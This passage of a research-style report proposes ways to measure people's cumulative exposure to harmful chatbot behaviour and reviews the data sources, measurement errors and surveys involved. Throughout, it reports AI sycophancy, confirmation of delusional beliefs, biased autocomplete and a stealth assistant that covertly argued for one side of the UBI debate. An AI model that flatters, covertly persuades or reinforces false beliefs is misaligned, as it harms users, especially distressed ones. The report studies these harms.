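Suppose a woman has 40 conversations about her relationship in January. If 25% of the chatbot's answers are sycophantic, she gets 10 sycophantic answers. If she acts on a tenth of those and each has a severity of 1, January contributes 1 to her exposure. If February is the same, and January's events have lost 61% of their weight by the end of February, her total is 1.39.

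The same formula could add up good events, such as corrected mistakes or useful explanations, but researchers would have to count these separately. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, the lowest grade, "none", covers both neutral replies and replies that helped someone work out what he wanted, so a score built from that scale can measure only harm. Subtracting good events from bad ones at the start would be unwise, because ten clear explanations of a tax form may do nothing to offset one bad piece of advice about a marriage.

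Chat logs record *n* well and are more reliable than people's own reports of their use. A single measurement soon goes out of date, though. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied about 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 people, who had downloaded their ChatGPT histories using their right of access under European data protection law. Conversations with GPT-4o were 33% more likely to concern health, 19% more likely to concern mental health and half as likely to concern programming as conversations with the older GPT-3.5. If event rates on ChatGPT follow the same pattern as on Claude, these people were moving towards the subjects with the most events.

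### Which events people act on

The share acted on is hard to define well, but the counts from Sharma and colleagues allow a loose definition. They found about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 720 of these (10%) showed signs of an adopted belief. The equivalent share for action distortion is about 2%. Both figures are minimums because they include only what users mentioned in the same conversation.

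Karnam and colleagues get a much higher figure. ChatGPT often ends a reply with a suggestion, phrased as a question or an offer, and they checked whether the user followed it. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and declined one in 24.6%, so they followed 43% of the suggestions ChatGPT made. The other 57.1% of exchanges contained no suggestion. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o to almost 50% after it.

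However, following a suggestion includes harmless choices, such as saying yes to "Would you like this as a table?" These figures show how readily people go along with a chatbot, which is only loosely related to how often they act on its bad advice. The labels are also rough, since GPT-4o assigned them and agreed with human judges on 75% of the exchanges they checked.

Laboratory studies can control whether the AI is wrong. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer on 32.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% when it agreed. Judging strangers' faces is low-stakes, and people might defend an opinion about their own sister more firmly.

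They might also resist less when the AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and a chatbot turned these into paragraphs. The researchers asked people to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Many of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate enough, but if a chatbot slightly misstates someone's opinion, she will often leave it uncorrected.

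A suggestion can influence someone who doesn't act on it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about disputed issues, some with an autocomplete tool that suggested phrases favouring one side. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that in the experiment on standardised testing, people with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too. The formula would give these people an *a* of zero and so an exposure of zero.

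Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning people about the bias made no difference, so asking users which events had influenced them would not help much. For this kind of influence, it would be better to drop *a* and count every biased suggestion that appears on screen.

### Severity

The grades mild, moderate and severe rank events but do not fix how many mild ones equal a severe one. That ratio has to be chosen, and the choice can make the same data look like a widespread small problem or a rare serious one. At the rates in Anthropic's summary, 100,000 conversations contain about 1,670 mild cases of reality distortion potential, 410 moderate ones and 76 severe ones. With severity weights of 1, 2 and 3, mild cases make up 61% of the total exposure and severe cases 8%. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, mild cases make up 12% and severe cases 57%.

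Researchers who estimate the burden of disease had the same difficulty in comparing deafness with back pain. They settled it with disability weights, derived from surveys in which people compare states of health. No similar weights exist for AI events. Until they do, a study could report exposure separately for each grade or show its results under several sets of weights.

### How quickly the influence fades

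The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes right after people wrote, so they cannot show whether the shift lasted. Most of the evidence on fading comes from experiments on political persuasion, where the AI makes its case openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the shift in their opinions remained one month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points, or 15% of the original, after a median of ten months.

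These two results don't fit a simple half-life. If the effect shrank by a fixed share every month, the one-month result would imply a half-life of about three weeks, and less than a thousandth of the effect would be left after ten months. It seems more likely that most of a shift fades quickly and a small part stays. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and the margin of error on the ten-month figure runs from about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

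Other kinds of influence may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a shift in moral judgements had not faded after two weeks, in a sample of 47 people. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a beneficial change that also lasted. After a reflective conversation with an AI, people were more willing to accept that they might be wrong, as measured by a questionnaire score, and their gain over a control group was the same size two weeks later. That study had 400 participants, but its margin of error allows for a loss of nearly half the effect. Persuasion with a three-week half-life would lose about a third in two weeks, so fading at that rate could have gone undetected even in this larger study.

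The weight determines whether exposure keeps building. The table shows a person's exposure after a year of one event a day, with every other term set to 1.

| Time for an event to lose half its weight | Exposure after one year |
|---|---|
| Never | 365 |
| 110 days (a constant rate of fading that fits the ten-month result) | 143 |
| 22 days (a constant rate that fits the one-month result) | 32 |

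With the 22-day half-life, exposure stops growing after a few months, so ten years of use produce the same total as one year. If nothing fades, ten years of use produce ten times the exposure of one year.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tests for build-up more directly. Participants used an assistant that covertly argued for one side of the debate over universal basic income (UBI) while helping them with other things. After eight weeks, the assistant had made little difference to their views. The dose was modest, since it mentioned UBI in only 11% of the conversations where it had an opportunity to. The result counts against the idea that occasional political nudges add up over two months. It is weaker evidence about flattery or bad personal advice, since people often ask for praise or advice, and on subjects they care about more.

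### A matrix of tasks and model versions

No outside researcher could read every conversation of every person in a large cohort. Epidemiologists who study workplace hazards face a similar problem. They can rarely measure what each welder breathed in 1985, so they estimate it from his job history alone, using a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives the typical exposure to each hazard in each job. The table often has separate values for different decades, because ventilation improves and employers replace dangerous materials.

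A matrix for AI would use tasks instead of jobs, kinds of event instead of hazards, and model versions instead of decades. Some of its cells can already be filled in.

| Task | Event | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | Claude, December 2025 | 9.5% |
| Society and culture | Same | Same | 6.2% |
| Healthcare and wellness | Same | Same | 5.6% |
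| Business and finance | Same | Same | 1.2% |
| Software development | Same | Same | Near 0 |
| Relationship guidance | Sycophancy | Claude, spring 2026 | 25% |
| Spiritual guidance | Sycophancy | Claude, spring 2026 | 38% |

Two people who each have 600 conversations a year would look identical in a study that counted only conversations. But if one talks only about business and the other only about relationships, the matrix gives 7 conversations with moderate or severe potential for the first person and 57 for the second.

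The column for models is the weakest. The December sample mixes several versions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounting for 62% of use, and has no separate rate for each. Anthropic's study of personal guidance does compare versions, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships. But that result comes from a stress test, in which researchers took real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model the first part, and graded what it wrote next. Choosing conversations where older models had failed may have favoured the newer one, so the rate in ordinary use may not have halved. If a release did halve a rate, the old cell would be wrong for everyone who switched to the new model.

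A smaller flaw is that the rows overlap. The five most common domains in the December sample add up to about 135% of conversations, so many conversations must belong to more than one domain. Multiplying each domain's count by its rate and adding the results would count some events twice.

A job-exposure matrix gives everyone in a job the same value, which is reasonable when they all breathe the same air. But chatbot users partly create their own exposure. The sycophancy rate doubles when the user argues back, and Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations with people who seemed distressed or dependent. The matrix will therefore underestimate exposure for the people who may be most easily harmed.

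That weakness has an advantage, because a value from the matrix depends only on the task and the model. If researchers instead counted events in each person's own chats, distress could raise the count, and they might mistake the distress for a result of the exposure. Distress can still affect which tasks someone chooses, but not when a company replaces one model with another. Researchers could therefore compare the same people in a cohort before and after such a change, as long as they also tracked people whose model stayed the same.

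### Why the average user misleads

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, or 0.076%. At that rate, a person who has ten conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, would have about 2.8 such conversations a year if they were spread evenly.

Ten conversations a day is heavy use. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged roughly 0.65 a day, although Karnam and colleagues recruited only people with at least 100 conversations. At 0.65 a day, the same rate means one severe case per person every five or six years.

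Cases are unlikely to be spread evenly across users, because severe ones often involve a user who keeps asking for confirmation of the same belief. If everyone has ten conversations a day and 5% of users receive all the cases, each of those users gets about 55 a year, more than one a week. The other 95% get none, although the average across all users is still 2.8 a year.

The amount of harm depends on the dose-response curve. Suppose damage begins only after twenty severe conversations in a year. An even spread would then harm almost no one, while the concentrated pattern would harm 5% of users. If a single severe conversation is enough, the even spread would harm about 94% of users within the year (the rest would have none by chance), and the concentrated pattern would still harm 5%.

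Nobody outside the companies knows which pattern is closer to the truth. Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately, without linking those from the same person, so their data don't show whether 55 severe conversations came from 55 people or one. This is probably the easiest gap in the formula to fill. Anthropic could link each user's conversations and publish how many users have none, one, or more than ten severe ones a year.

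### Total, average, peak and duration

Even a complete record of one person's events does not determine her dose. The table shows four invented patterns of sycophantic replies over a year.

| Pattern | Total | Monthly average | Highest month | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a month all year | 60 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 a month from June to August | 60 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| 60 in March, then none | 60 | 5 | 60 | 1 |
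| 10 a month all year | 120 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The last person has twice the total and average dose of anyone else. The person with 60 in March has by far the highest peak but the shortest duration.

The best measure depends on how the harm is supposed to work. A total suits damage that never heals, as with asbestos fibres that stay in the lung. An average suits an effect that rises and falls with current use, such as a habit of checking every decision with a chatbot. If the worry is that someone loses touch with reality during two intense weeks, the peak matters most and an annual total would bury it. Duration fits lost skill, because a translator who stops translating gets out of practice at about the same speed whether the machine does five pages a day or fifty. (Studies in which people stop using AI offer some evidence that account tenure matters more than daily time.)

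Like the researchers who studied lead exposure, teams that run cohort studies of AI users should agree in advance how to choose among the four measures, preferably with a reason to expect one to fit.

### Haber's rule

Using the total as the dose assumes that intensity and time are interchangeable. Toxicologists call this Haber's rule, after Fritz Haber, the German chemist who directed work on poison gas in the First World War. It holds that the harm from a gas depends on its concentration multiplied by the time someone breathes it:

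*C* × *t* = *k*

If 60 parts per million for 10 minutes causes a certain injury, then 10 parts per million for an hour should cause the same one, because concentration multiplied by minutes is 600 in both cases.

For a chatbot, concentration could be the share of replies that are sycophantic, and time could be the number of replies. The product of the two is 60 both for someone who gets 1,000 replies of which 6% are sycophantic and for someone who gets 6,000 of which 1% are.

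The rule works best when damage builds up and the body repairs little of it during the exposure. It fails for alcohol because the liver clears a single drink before the next one, so one drink a night for two weeks does less harm than fourteen in one evening, even though the product is the same. It also fails when exposure below some threshold does no harm. For many gases, toxicologists use *C*ⁿ × *t* instead, with *n* fitted to the data. If *n* is 2, the 10 minutes at high concentration are six times as harmful as the hour at low concentration.

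Persuasion seems to act more like alcohol, where concentrated doses do more harm, than like asbestos, where the total dose matters most. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, one open conversation shifted opinions by 12.9 points, while eight weeks of scattered hints in the stealth experiment had very little effect. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and scales, and nobody matched the total amount of argument. A proper test would give one group 60 persuasive messages in a day and another the same 60 over two months, then measure both at the same interval after their last message. If both groups were equally persuaded, Haber's rule would hold for that kind of influence.

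Skill may show the opposite pattern. An afternoon of heavy reliance on a chatbot probably does no harm to a programmer's skill, but light reliance every day for three years might, if it replaces the practice that kept her good. Duration would then matter more than intensity, and a single exposure formula could not work for both outcomes.

### The order of events

All of these measures add up events without accounting for their order. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that the danger often comes from that order. They are mostly psychiatrists and researchers at King's College London, and they focus on the minority of users who drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks of conversation. Most safety tests grade only one reply, or the last of a handful. Morrin and colleagues compare this to offering help with alcohol only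 to people who already have jaundice.

Suppose two men each suspect that their colleagues are plotting against them. Each gets ten replies from a chatbot, five that question the idea and five that confirm it. The first man gets the questioning replies before the confirming ones, and the second gets them in the reverse order. Both men score five on the formula, but the first man's conversation ends with five confirmations in a row, each perhaps making the next easier to believe.

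Sharma and colleagues found something like the first pattern. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew over the conversation as the user asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. When people asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send, the level mostly stayed the same. So a plain count may be adequate for value judgements and actions but not for beliefs.

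The length of a conversation can also change the event rate. Morrin and colleagues cite an OpenAI test of 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version held steady. For the August model, ten conversations of four turns were safer than one conversation of forty. A matrix with a single rate per task would treat early and late turns as equivalent.

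Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to report results turn by turn, including how many turns pass before the first warning sign and whether the chatbot repairs contradictions. They add that a transcript is not enough, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain the person feels, whether he would consider evidence against his view, and how strongly he wants to continue, and could later find out how he slept. These questions would detect improvement as easily as harm, for instance if someone became less certain of a false belief.

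The evidence for all this comes largely from clinical reports of severe cases and from simulated conversations. It is unknown whether the order of 65 mildly flattering replies over a year matters, and it would be hard to find out. Even ten replies, five confirming and five questioning, can occur in 252 orders, too many for researchers to compare one by one in a cohort. They would have to choose a few features in advance, such as the longest run of confirmations or the time until the first challenge. They can calculate these if they record each event's date and place in the conversation, but not if they keep only a yearly total.

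## How accurately a person's AI use can be measured

To measure a person's exposure, researchers need to know which AI systems she uses, how often, and for what. They can ask her, log her activity on her browser or phone, persuade her to donate her chat history, or obtain records from the companies that provide the systems.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
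| Self-report | Use of every service, reasons for using it, and people who use none | Exact amounts, and habits people do not notice | Small if the questions are general |
| Browser or phone logs | The time and length of each visit | What the conversation was about, and use on other devices | The software may also record unrelated sites and apps |
| Donated chat history | Full text with dates, and sometimes the model version | Deleted chats, other services, and people who refuse | High, because the text is intimate and often concerns other people too |
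| Company records | Nearly every conversation on one service | Non-users, other services, and the user's health or skill | Users may not know which studies include them |

### What people get wrong about their own use

Asking people how much they use AI is the cheapest way to measure it, and most surveys rely on this method. Before chatbots were common, researchers compared people's reports of their phone and social media use with logs. Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled those comparisons in a 2021 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.38. People who reported more use tended to use more, but individual answers were poor estimates of actual use.

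People also misjudge what they use a chatbot for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal questions by which of eight roles the user gives the AI. In four roles the AI supplies the judgement, for example as a "decision-maker" ("What should my fitness goals be?"). In the other four it helps users reach their own, for example as a "strategist" ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). The researchers asked 52 Americans to rank the roles by how often they used them, then had an automatic grader label the 140,834 messages in their ChatGPT or Claude histories.

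Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Picking one of the eight roles at random would have given six or seven correct answers.

People mostly erred by understating how often they used AI in the four roles in which it supplies judgement. When one of these roles was among a person's three most frequent, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the more independent roles. Decision-maker ranked first in the chat histories but third in people's own rankings. "Deliberator", in which the AI lays out considerations without choosing, ranked second to last in the histories but second in people's own rankings.

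Some of this gap may come from the grader, which agreed with human judges on only 72 to 74% of test messages, or from people who understood the roles differently. But random grading mistakes would not explain why the errors favoured the more flattering roles. After seeing their results, 92% of participants agreed the report was accurate, but that is weak support because people can be quick to accept a confident analysis of themselves.

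A second comparison used a question that people might be embarrassed to answer. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others took part in a list experiment, in which each person reports how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. By comparing average counts for lists with and without the statement about AI use, the researchers estimated that 14.2% had used AI this way, which was not reliably different from the 11.3% who said so directly.

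They also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the times of those users' Prolific submissions. By this measure, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help at least once. Only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, but if they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes.

Forgetting seems a more likely explanation than embarrassment, since anonymity barely changed the answers and people had used ChatGPT in only 1% of submissions. The 68.4% may also be too high, because the 408 workers made about 1,750 submissions each and one false positive from the automatic grader was enough to count a worker as having ever used AI.

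The wording of a question can make people's reports of their AI use inaccurate. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. When asked for their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they could use their own words. Among the 237 people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a grader classed as companionship.

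These figures conflict less than they seem to, because having companionship as a main purpose is a much stricter test than having one companion-like conversation among the 20 or so that each donor supplied. But a study that counted only the 11.8% as exposed would put many people with companion-like conversations in its comparison group.

### Logs and donated histories

Traffic logs don't rely on people remembering their use. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites between February 2024 and March 2026. These counts help track adoption across countries, but they leave out conversations in phone apps and don't distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for advice about a divorce. A log on one participant's devices could cover her apps as well, but it would have to record text to distinguish such requests.

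A donated history contains the text of the conversations, and a person can usually obtain it even if the company doesn't cooperate with the research. Karnam and colleagues relied on the European right of access, while Cheng and colleagues used the services' own download tools. But the file may contain years of confessions, medical details and complaints about relatives who never agreed to take part.

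Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by never storing the conversations. Their tool read each history in the participant's browser and sent the text through their server to Google's Gemini model for grading. The participant then downloaded a file containing only labels, dates and totals, which she could inspect before deciding whether to share it with the researchers. Because the researchers have no copy of the text, they cannot regrade the conversations if they later find a better method, which matters for a cohort meant to last ten years.

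Showing people their own results can change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. After reading their reports, 19 of the 52 participants said they intended to hand fewer judgements to AI. Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether they did, but researchers running a cohort study would be wise to withhold such reports until the end, or to give them to a random half of the participants and measure the difference.

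### Who donates

Most people do not donate their data. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study by Keusch and colleagues in which about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users said they were willing to donate. Only about a third of those willing, or roughly 27% of the whole group, completed the donation. People who trusted researchers were more likely to agree and to finish.

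Donation rates for chatbot histories are similar. Sehgal and colleagues drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users (27%) donated their histories. Zhang and colleagues obtained chats from 21% of the people they surveyed, and Cheng and colleagues from 37% of those who qualified for their study. To qualify, people had to use Claude or ChatGPT regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 qualified.

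Low participation matters little if donors resemble people who don't donate. Sehgal and colleagues checked this in one situation by asking the 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to also donate their Prolific records. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the 342 who did not had 0.259. The two groups also differed little in age, gender, ethnicity or country.

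This is reassuring about people who drop out between a first and second request, but it doesn't cover the 2,117 eligible users who never donated a chat history and who may have had more to hide.

Researchers can partly correct for refusals if the people who refuse have answered a survey. Suppose 30% of users with many friends donate their chats, but only 10% of users with few friends do. Researchers can count each donor in the second group three times as heavily as each donor in the first, so that both groups are represented in proportion to their size. They can also model the decision to donate and the outcome together. Zhang and colleagues' chat-based models include all 1,131 survey respondents, not just the 237 donors, so they can use what is known about people who kept their chats private. This makes the estimates less precise. The margin of error for the link between intensity of use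 and wellbeing is more than twice as wide in the chat-based model as in the one based on people's stated purpose.

Weighting cannot correct for differences that the survey did not record. If isolated people who donate their conversations have milder ones than isolated people who refuse, giving the donors more weight will not make up for the missing harsher conversations.

The problem gets worse when people choose individual chats to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI had selected and donated. The researchers kept 145 after removing short chats and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. Such a collection can show how companion chatbots sometimes respond to vulnerable people, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often these responses occur, because nobody knows how many conversations the donors left out. Where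 possible, researchers should ask for a complete export.

### What company records leave out

Companies can observe nearly all use of their own products without relying on users' memories or on volunteers. The largest gap in their data is people who do not use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare research based on company data to studying the effects of smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes.

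In AmeriSpeak, a nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, so the other 43% would be missing from any company's records of personal use. The missing people tend to have less education. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Income and education also affect health, so a study that took its non-users from another source would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of education and income.

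The survey also shows that overall use is a poor proxy for particular uses. About 17% of adults used AI for health, including symptom checkers and fitness apps, but the share was 30% among Black adults, 16% among white adults and 9% among Hispanic adults. The samples for each group are small. If health advice from AI helps or harms people, these groups will not be affected equally.

One company's records are incomplete even for its own users, because many of them also use other services. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) puts the share of US adults who ever use ChatGPT at 44%, Gemini at 24%, Copilot at 17% and Claude at 6%. Among the 408 ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' study, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. A woman who moves her late-night conversations from ChatGPT to Character.AI would appear in OpenAI's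 records to have cut down her AI use.

Companies also decide which conversations to include in their published reports. The AI Observatory, an independent project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, formerly of MIT, tested how much this matters. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the team's paper, *The AI Observatory*, combines seven existing datasets containing 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. The team applied the work-focused filter from Anthropic's Economic Index reports to this collection, which removed 48% of the conversations.

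The filter removed personal and sensitive subjects disproportionately. Harassment or hate appeared in 27.5% of the excluded conversations, compared with 5.66% in Anthropic's analysis. The corresponding figures were 16.7% and 2.4% for sexual content, and 44.2% and 31.2% for health or relationships. Disempowerment potential and sycophancy are most common in personal conversations, which an exposure measure based on the filtered data would tend to miss.

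The Economic Index is meant to study work, so the 48% figure does not show that Anthropic concealed half of its data. The Index's January 2026 report classed only 46% of consumer conversations as work and counted personal and educational use separately. Anthropic's studies of disempowerment and personal guidance selected conversations in other ways, so the figure does not apply to them. The Observatory's collection is not a fair sample of all AI use, because its seven sources recruited people differently and donors may have held back their most sensitive chats. If they did, a work filter could remove an even larger share of real use.

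### Who controls the data

The Observatory had to work with old donated conversations because AI companies keep the complete records to themselves. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Reuel on the companies' reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Drug companies also study their own products, but Parikh and colleagues point out that governments require them to report data that outsiders can use. AI companies have no equivalent duty to give researchers access to chatbot records.

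Some AI companies have begun to share summaries of how people use their products. OpenAI regularly publishes figures on ChatGPT use through a project called Signals, which it says shares "patterns, not people." Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that Anthropic went a little further in a pilot, letting groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, choose their own questions and analyse aggregate results from real conversations.

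Researchers can estimate event rates from aggregates, but to find out whether the people who received the most flattery were lonelier a year later, they need to link each person's exposure to her own outcomes. Parikh and colleagues also ask for independent audits and for access methods that protect privacy. One such method would let a cohort member authorise a company to send researchers her monthly counts of each kind of event, without any text. Anton Leicht, whose essay on AI and jobs MINT Research summarises, wants developers to give detailed usage data to government statistical agencies, mainly to track AI's effects on work.

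Until then, outsiders can use conversations that people have posted publicly. *sharetrawl* (2026) has collected 244,484 of these from nine platforms. According to its description, public datasets run 6 to 12 months behind current use and often remove toxic replies. Removing them makes the data safer to publish but less suitable for counting harmful events. People also post the conversations they find funny, impressive or alarming, which are unlikely to be typical.

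### Random error hides effects

The consequences of measurement error depend on its pattern. The simplest pattern is classical error, in which a person's recorded use equals her true use plus a random mistake. The mistakes average zero and have nothing to do with her true use or her outcome. Statisticians describe how much of the variation in the records is real with a quantity called reliability:

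reliability = variance of true use ÷ (variance of true use + variance of the mistakes)

When researchers plot an outcome against the recorded dose, the slope they find is too shallow:

observed slope = true slope × reliability

Under classical error, reliability is the square of the correlation between recorded and true use. If that correlation is 0.4, close to the average that Parry and colleagues found for older media, reliability is 0.4², or 0.16. If each extra daily hour with a chatbot raises a loneliness score by 0.10 points, the estimated rise will be only 0.10 × 0.16, or 0.016 points. Classical error would shrink the estimate of a real benefit by the same factor.

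Measurement error also makes effects harder to detect. The observed correlation between dose and outcome is only 0.4 times the true one, so a true correlation of 0.10 appears as 0.04. A study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, but about 4,900 to detect one of 0.04.

A smaller validation study can help correct the slope. Researchers might collect both survey answers and full logs from 200 members of a cohort, estimate the reliability, and divide the slope by it, so that 0.016 ÷ 0.16 gives back 0.10. But the reliability is the square of the correlation between the two measures, and a correlation of 0.4 in 200 people has a margin of error from about 0.28 to 0.51. The corrected slope could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.21, even before allowing for other uncertainty.

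The correction also assumes that reporting errors are random. If everyone reported exactly half of their true hours, reported and true use would correlate perfectly, but the slope per reported hour would be twice the slope per true hour.

### Group averages cause a different error

A job-exposure matrix, or a similar table for AI tasks, assigns every member of a group the group's average exposure. This produces Berkson error, in which people's true exposures vary around the recorded value, whereas in classical error the recorded values vary around the true exposure.

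Suppose accountants use AI for an average of one hour a day and copywriters for three, and each extra daily hour raises a person's loneliness score by 0.10. Individual accountants may use it for ten minutes or two hours, but the study records the group average of one hour for all of them. If the groups are otherwise alike, copywriters will score 0.20 higher on average, and dividing by the two-hour difference gives the correct slope of 0.10. The variation within each group makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it towards zero.

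For this reason a crude average can sometimes be better than a detailed but unreliable answer from each person. But this advantage depends on the averages being accurate and the effect changing linearly with dose. If harm begins only above four hours a day, a group in which everyone uses AI for two hours a day will have none, while a group with the same average but a few six-hour users will have some. A study based on group averages would record the same dose for both. It would also miss a benefit that appears only at moderate use if one group consisted of moderate users and another, with the same average, mixed non-users with very heavy users.

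### When mood affects the answer

Both kinds of error can occur without creating an association where none exists. A mistake that depends on the outcome can create one.

Suppose 1,000 people take a survey, and 200 of them are in low spirits. AI use is unrelated to mood, so half of those in low spirits and half of the others are heavy users, and the rest are light users. Everyone answers correctly, except that a fifth of the light users in low spirits call themselves heavy users, perhaps because they feel guilty about wasted time.

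| | In low spirits | Everyone else | Share in low spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they are heavy users | 120 | 400 | 23% |
| Say they are light users | 80 | 400 | 17% |

Self-described heavy users now appear to have 1.38 times the risk of low spirits, although the true relative risk is 1. If shame had instead led a fifth of the heavy users in low spirits to call themselves light users, the two rows would be swapped and AI use would seem to protect people from low spirits. Recruiting 100,000 people would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer without removing the error.

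Dividing by the average reliability would not help either, because it would enlarge the false association. Researchers would have to compare reports with logs separately for people in good and low moods. Logs are the better protection, because a person's mood on the day of the survey cannot change the time stamps on her earlier messages. Mood can still affect whether she agrees to donate her chat history, so researchers should record it before asking for the history.

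## Surveys taken at one point in time

The quickest way to look for a link between AI use and mental health is a cross-sectional survey, which asks thousands of people about both in a single questionnaire. Unlike company records, it includes people who never use AI, so it can show whether users are better or worse off than non-users. But it cannot rule out reverse causation, because it does not show whether the AI use or the symptoms came first.

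### Daily use and depression in the United States

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 adults who took an online survey in April and May 2025. The survey asked how often they used AI, with seven options from "never" to "multiple times a day". More than half (54.4%) chose "never", and 10.3% used AI at least once a day. The survey also measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

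Of the daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. The odds of scoring that high (the number of people at or above the cutoff divided by the number below it) were 0.47 for daily users and 0.35 for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.35. Daily users were also younger, richer, better educated, more urban and more often male. After adjusting for these differences and for race and ethnicity, Perlis and colleagues found that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 1.46.

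They also found that average symptom scores were 1.08 points higher among people who used AI once a day than among people who never used it, and 0.86 points higher among those who used it several times a day (about 0.16 and 0.13 SD). If each extra use did a little more damage, the heaviest users should have had the highest scores. The margins of error overlap so much that scores could still rise slightly with use, but these two figures show no sign of it.

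The association does not seem to come from being online a lot in general. People who used AI often were no more likely to use social media often, and adjusting for social media use made no difference. Personal use of AI was associated with a score 0.31 points higher, while use for work or school showed no clear association.

The association also varied with age. Daily users aged 45 to 64 had 1.54 times the odds of at least moderate depression, and those aged 25 to 44 had 1.32 times the odds. Perlis and colleagues found no clear association among people aged 18 to 24 or over 64. However, these groups included only 214 and 155 daily users, respectively, so the survey could easily have missed an association.

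Perlis and colleagues say their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as the reverse. A depressed person who sleeps badly and has stopped calling friends may well start talking to a chatbot at 3 a.m. Even if the chatbot helped her, she would still appear in the survey as a depressed daily user.

### What a frequency score mixes together

*Beyond Frequency* (Cao, Zhai and Zheng, 2026) surveyed 3,283 university students in China, mostly in the southern region of Guangxi. How often they used AI had no clear relationship with depressive symptoms or life satisfaction, but what they used it for did.

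The table shows how far the depressive symptoms of students who used AI for each purpose differed from those of students who did not, allowing for overall frequency, the other purposes and family background. (The differences are calculated from the study's standardised coefficients.)

| Purpose | Share of students | Difference in depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 87.0% | 0.26 SD lower |
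| Translation | 61.0% | 0.12 SD lower |
| Writing assistance | 65.6% | 0.13 SD higher |
| Programming | 17.4% | 0.15 SD higher |
| Chat or companionship | 19.3% | 0.10 SD higher |

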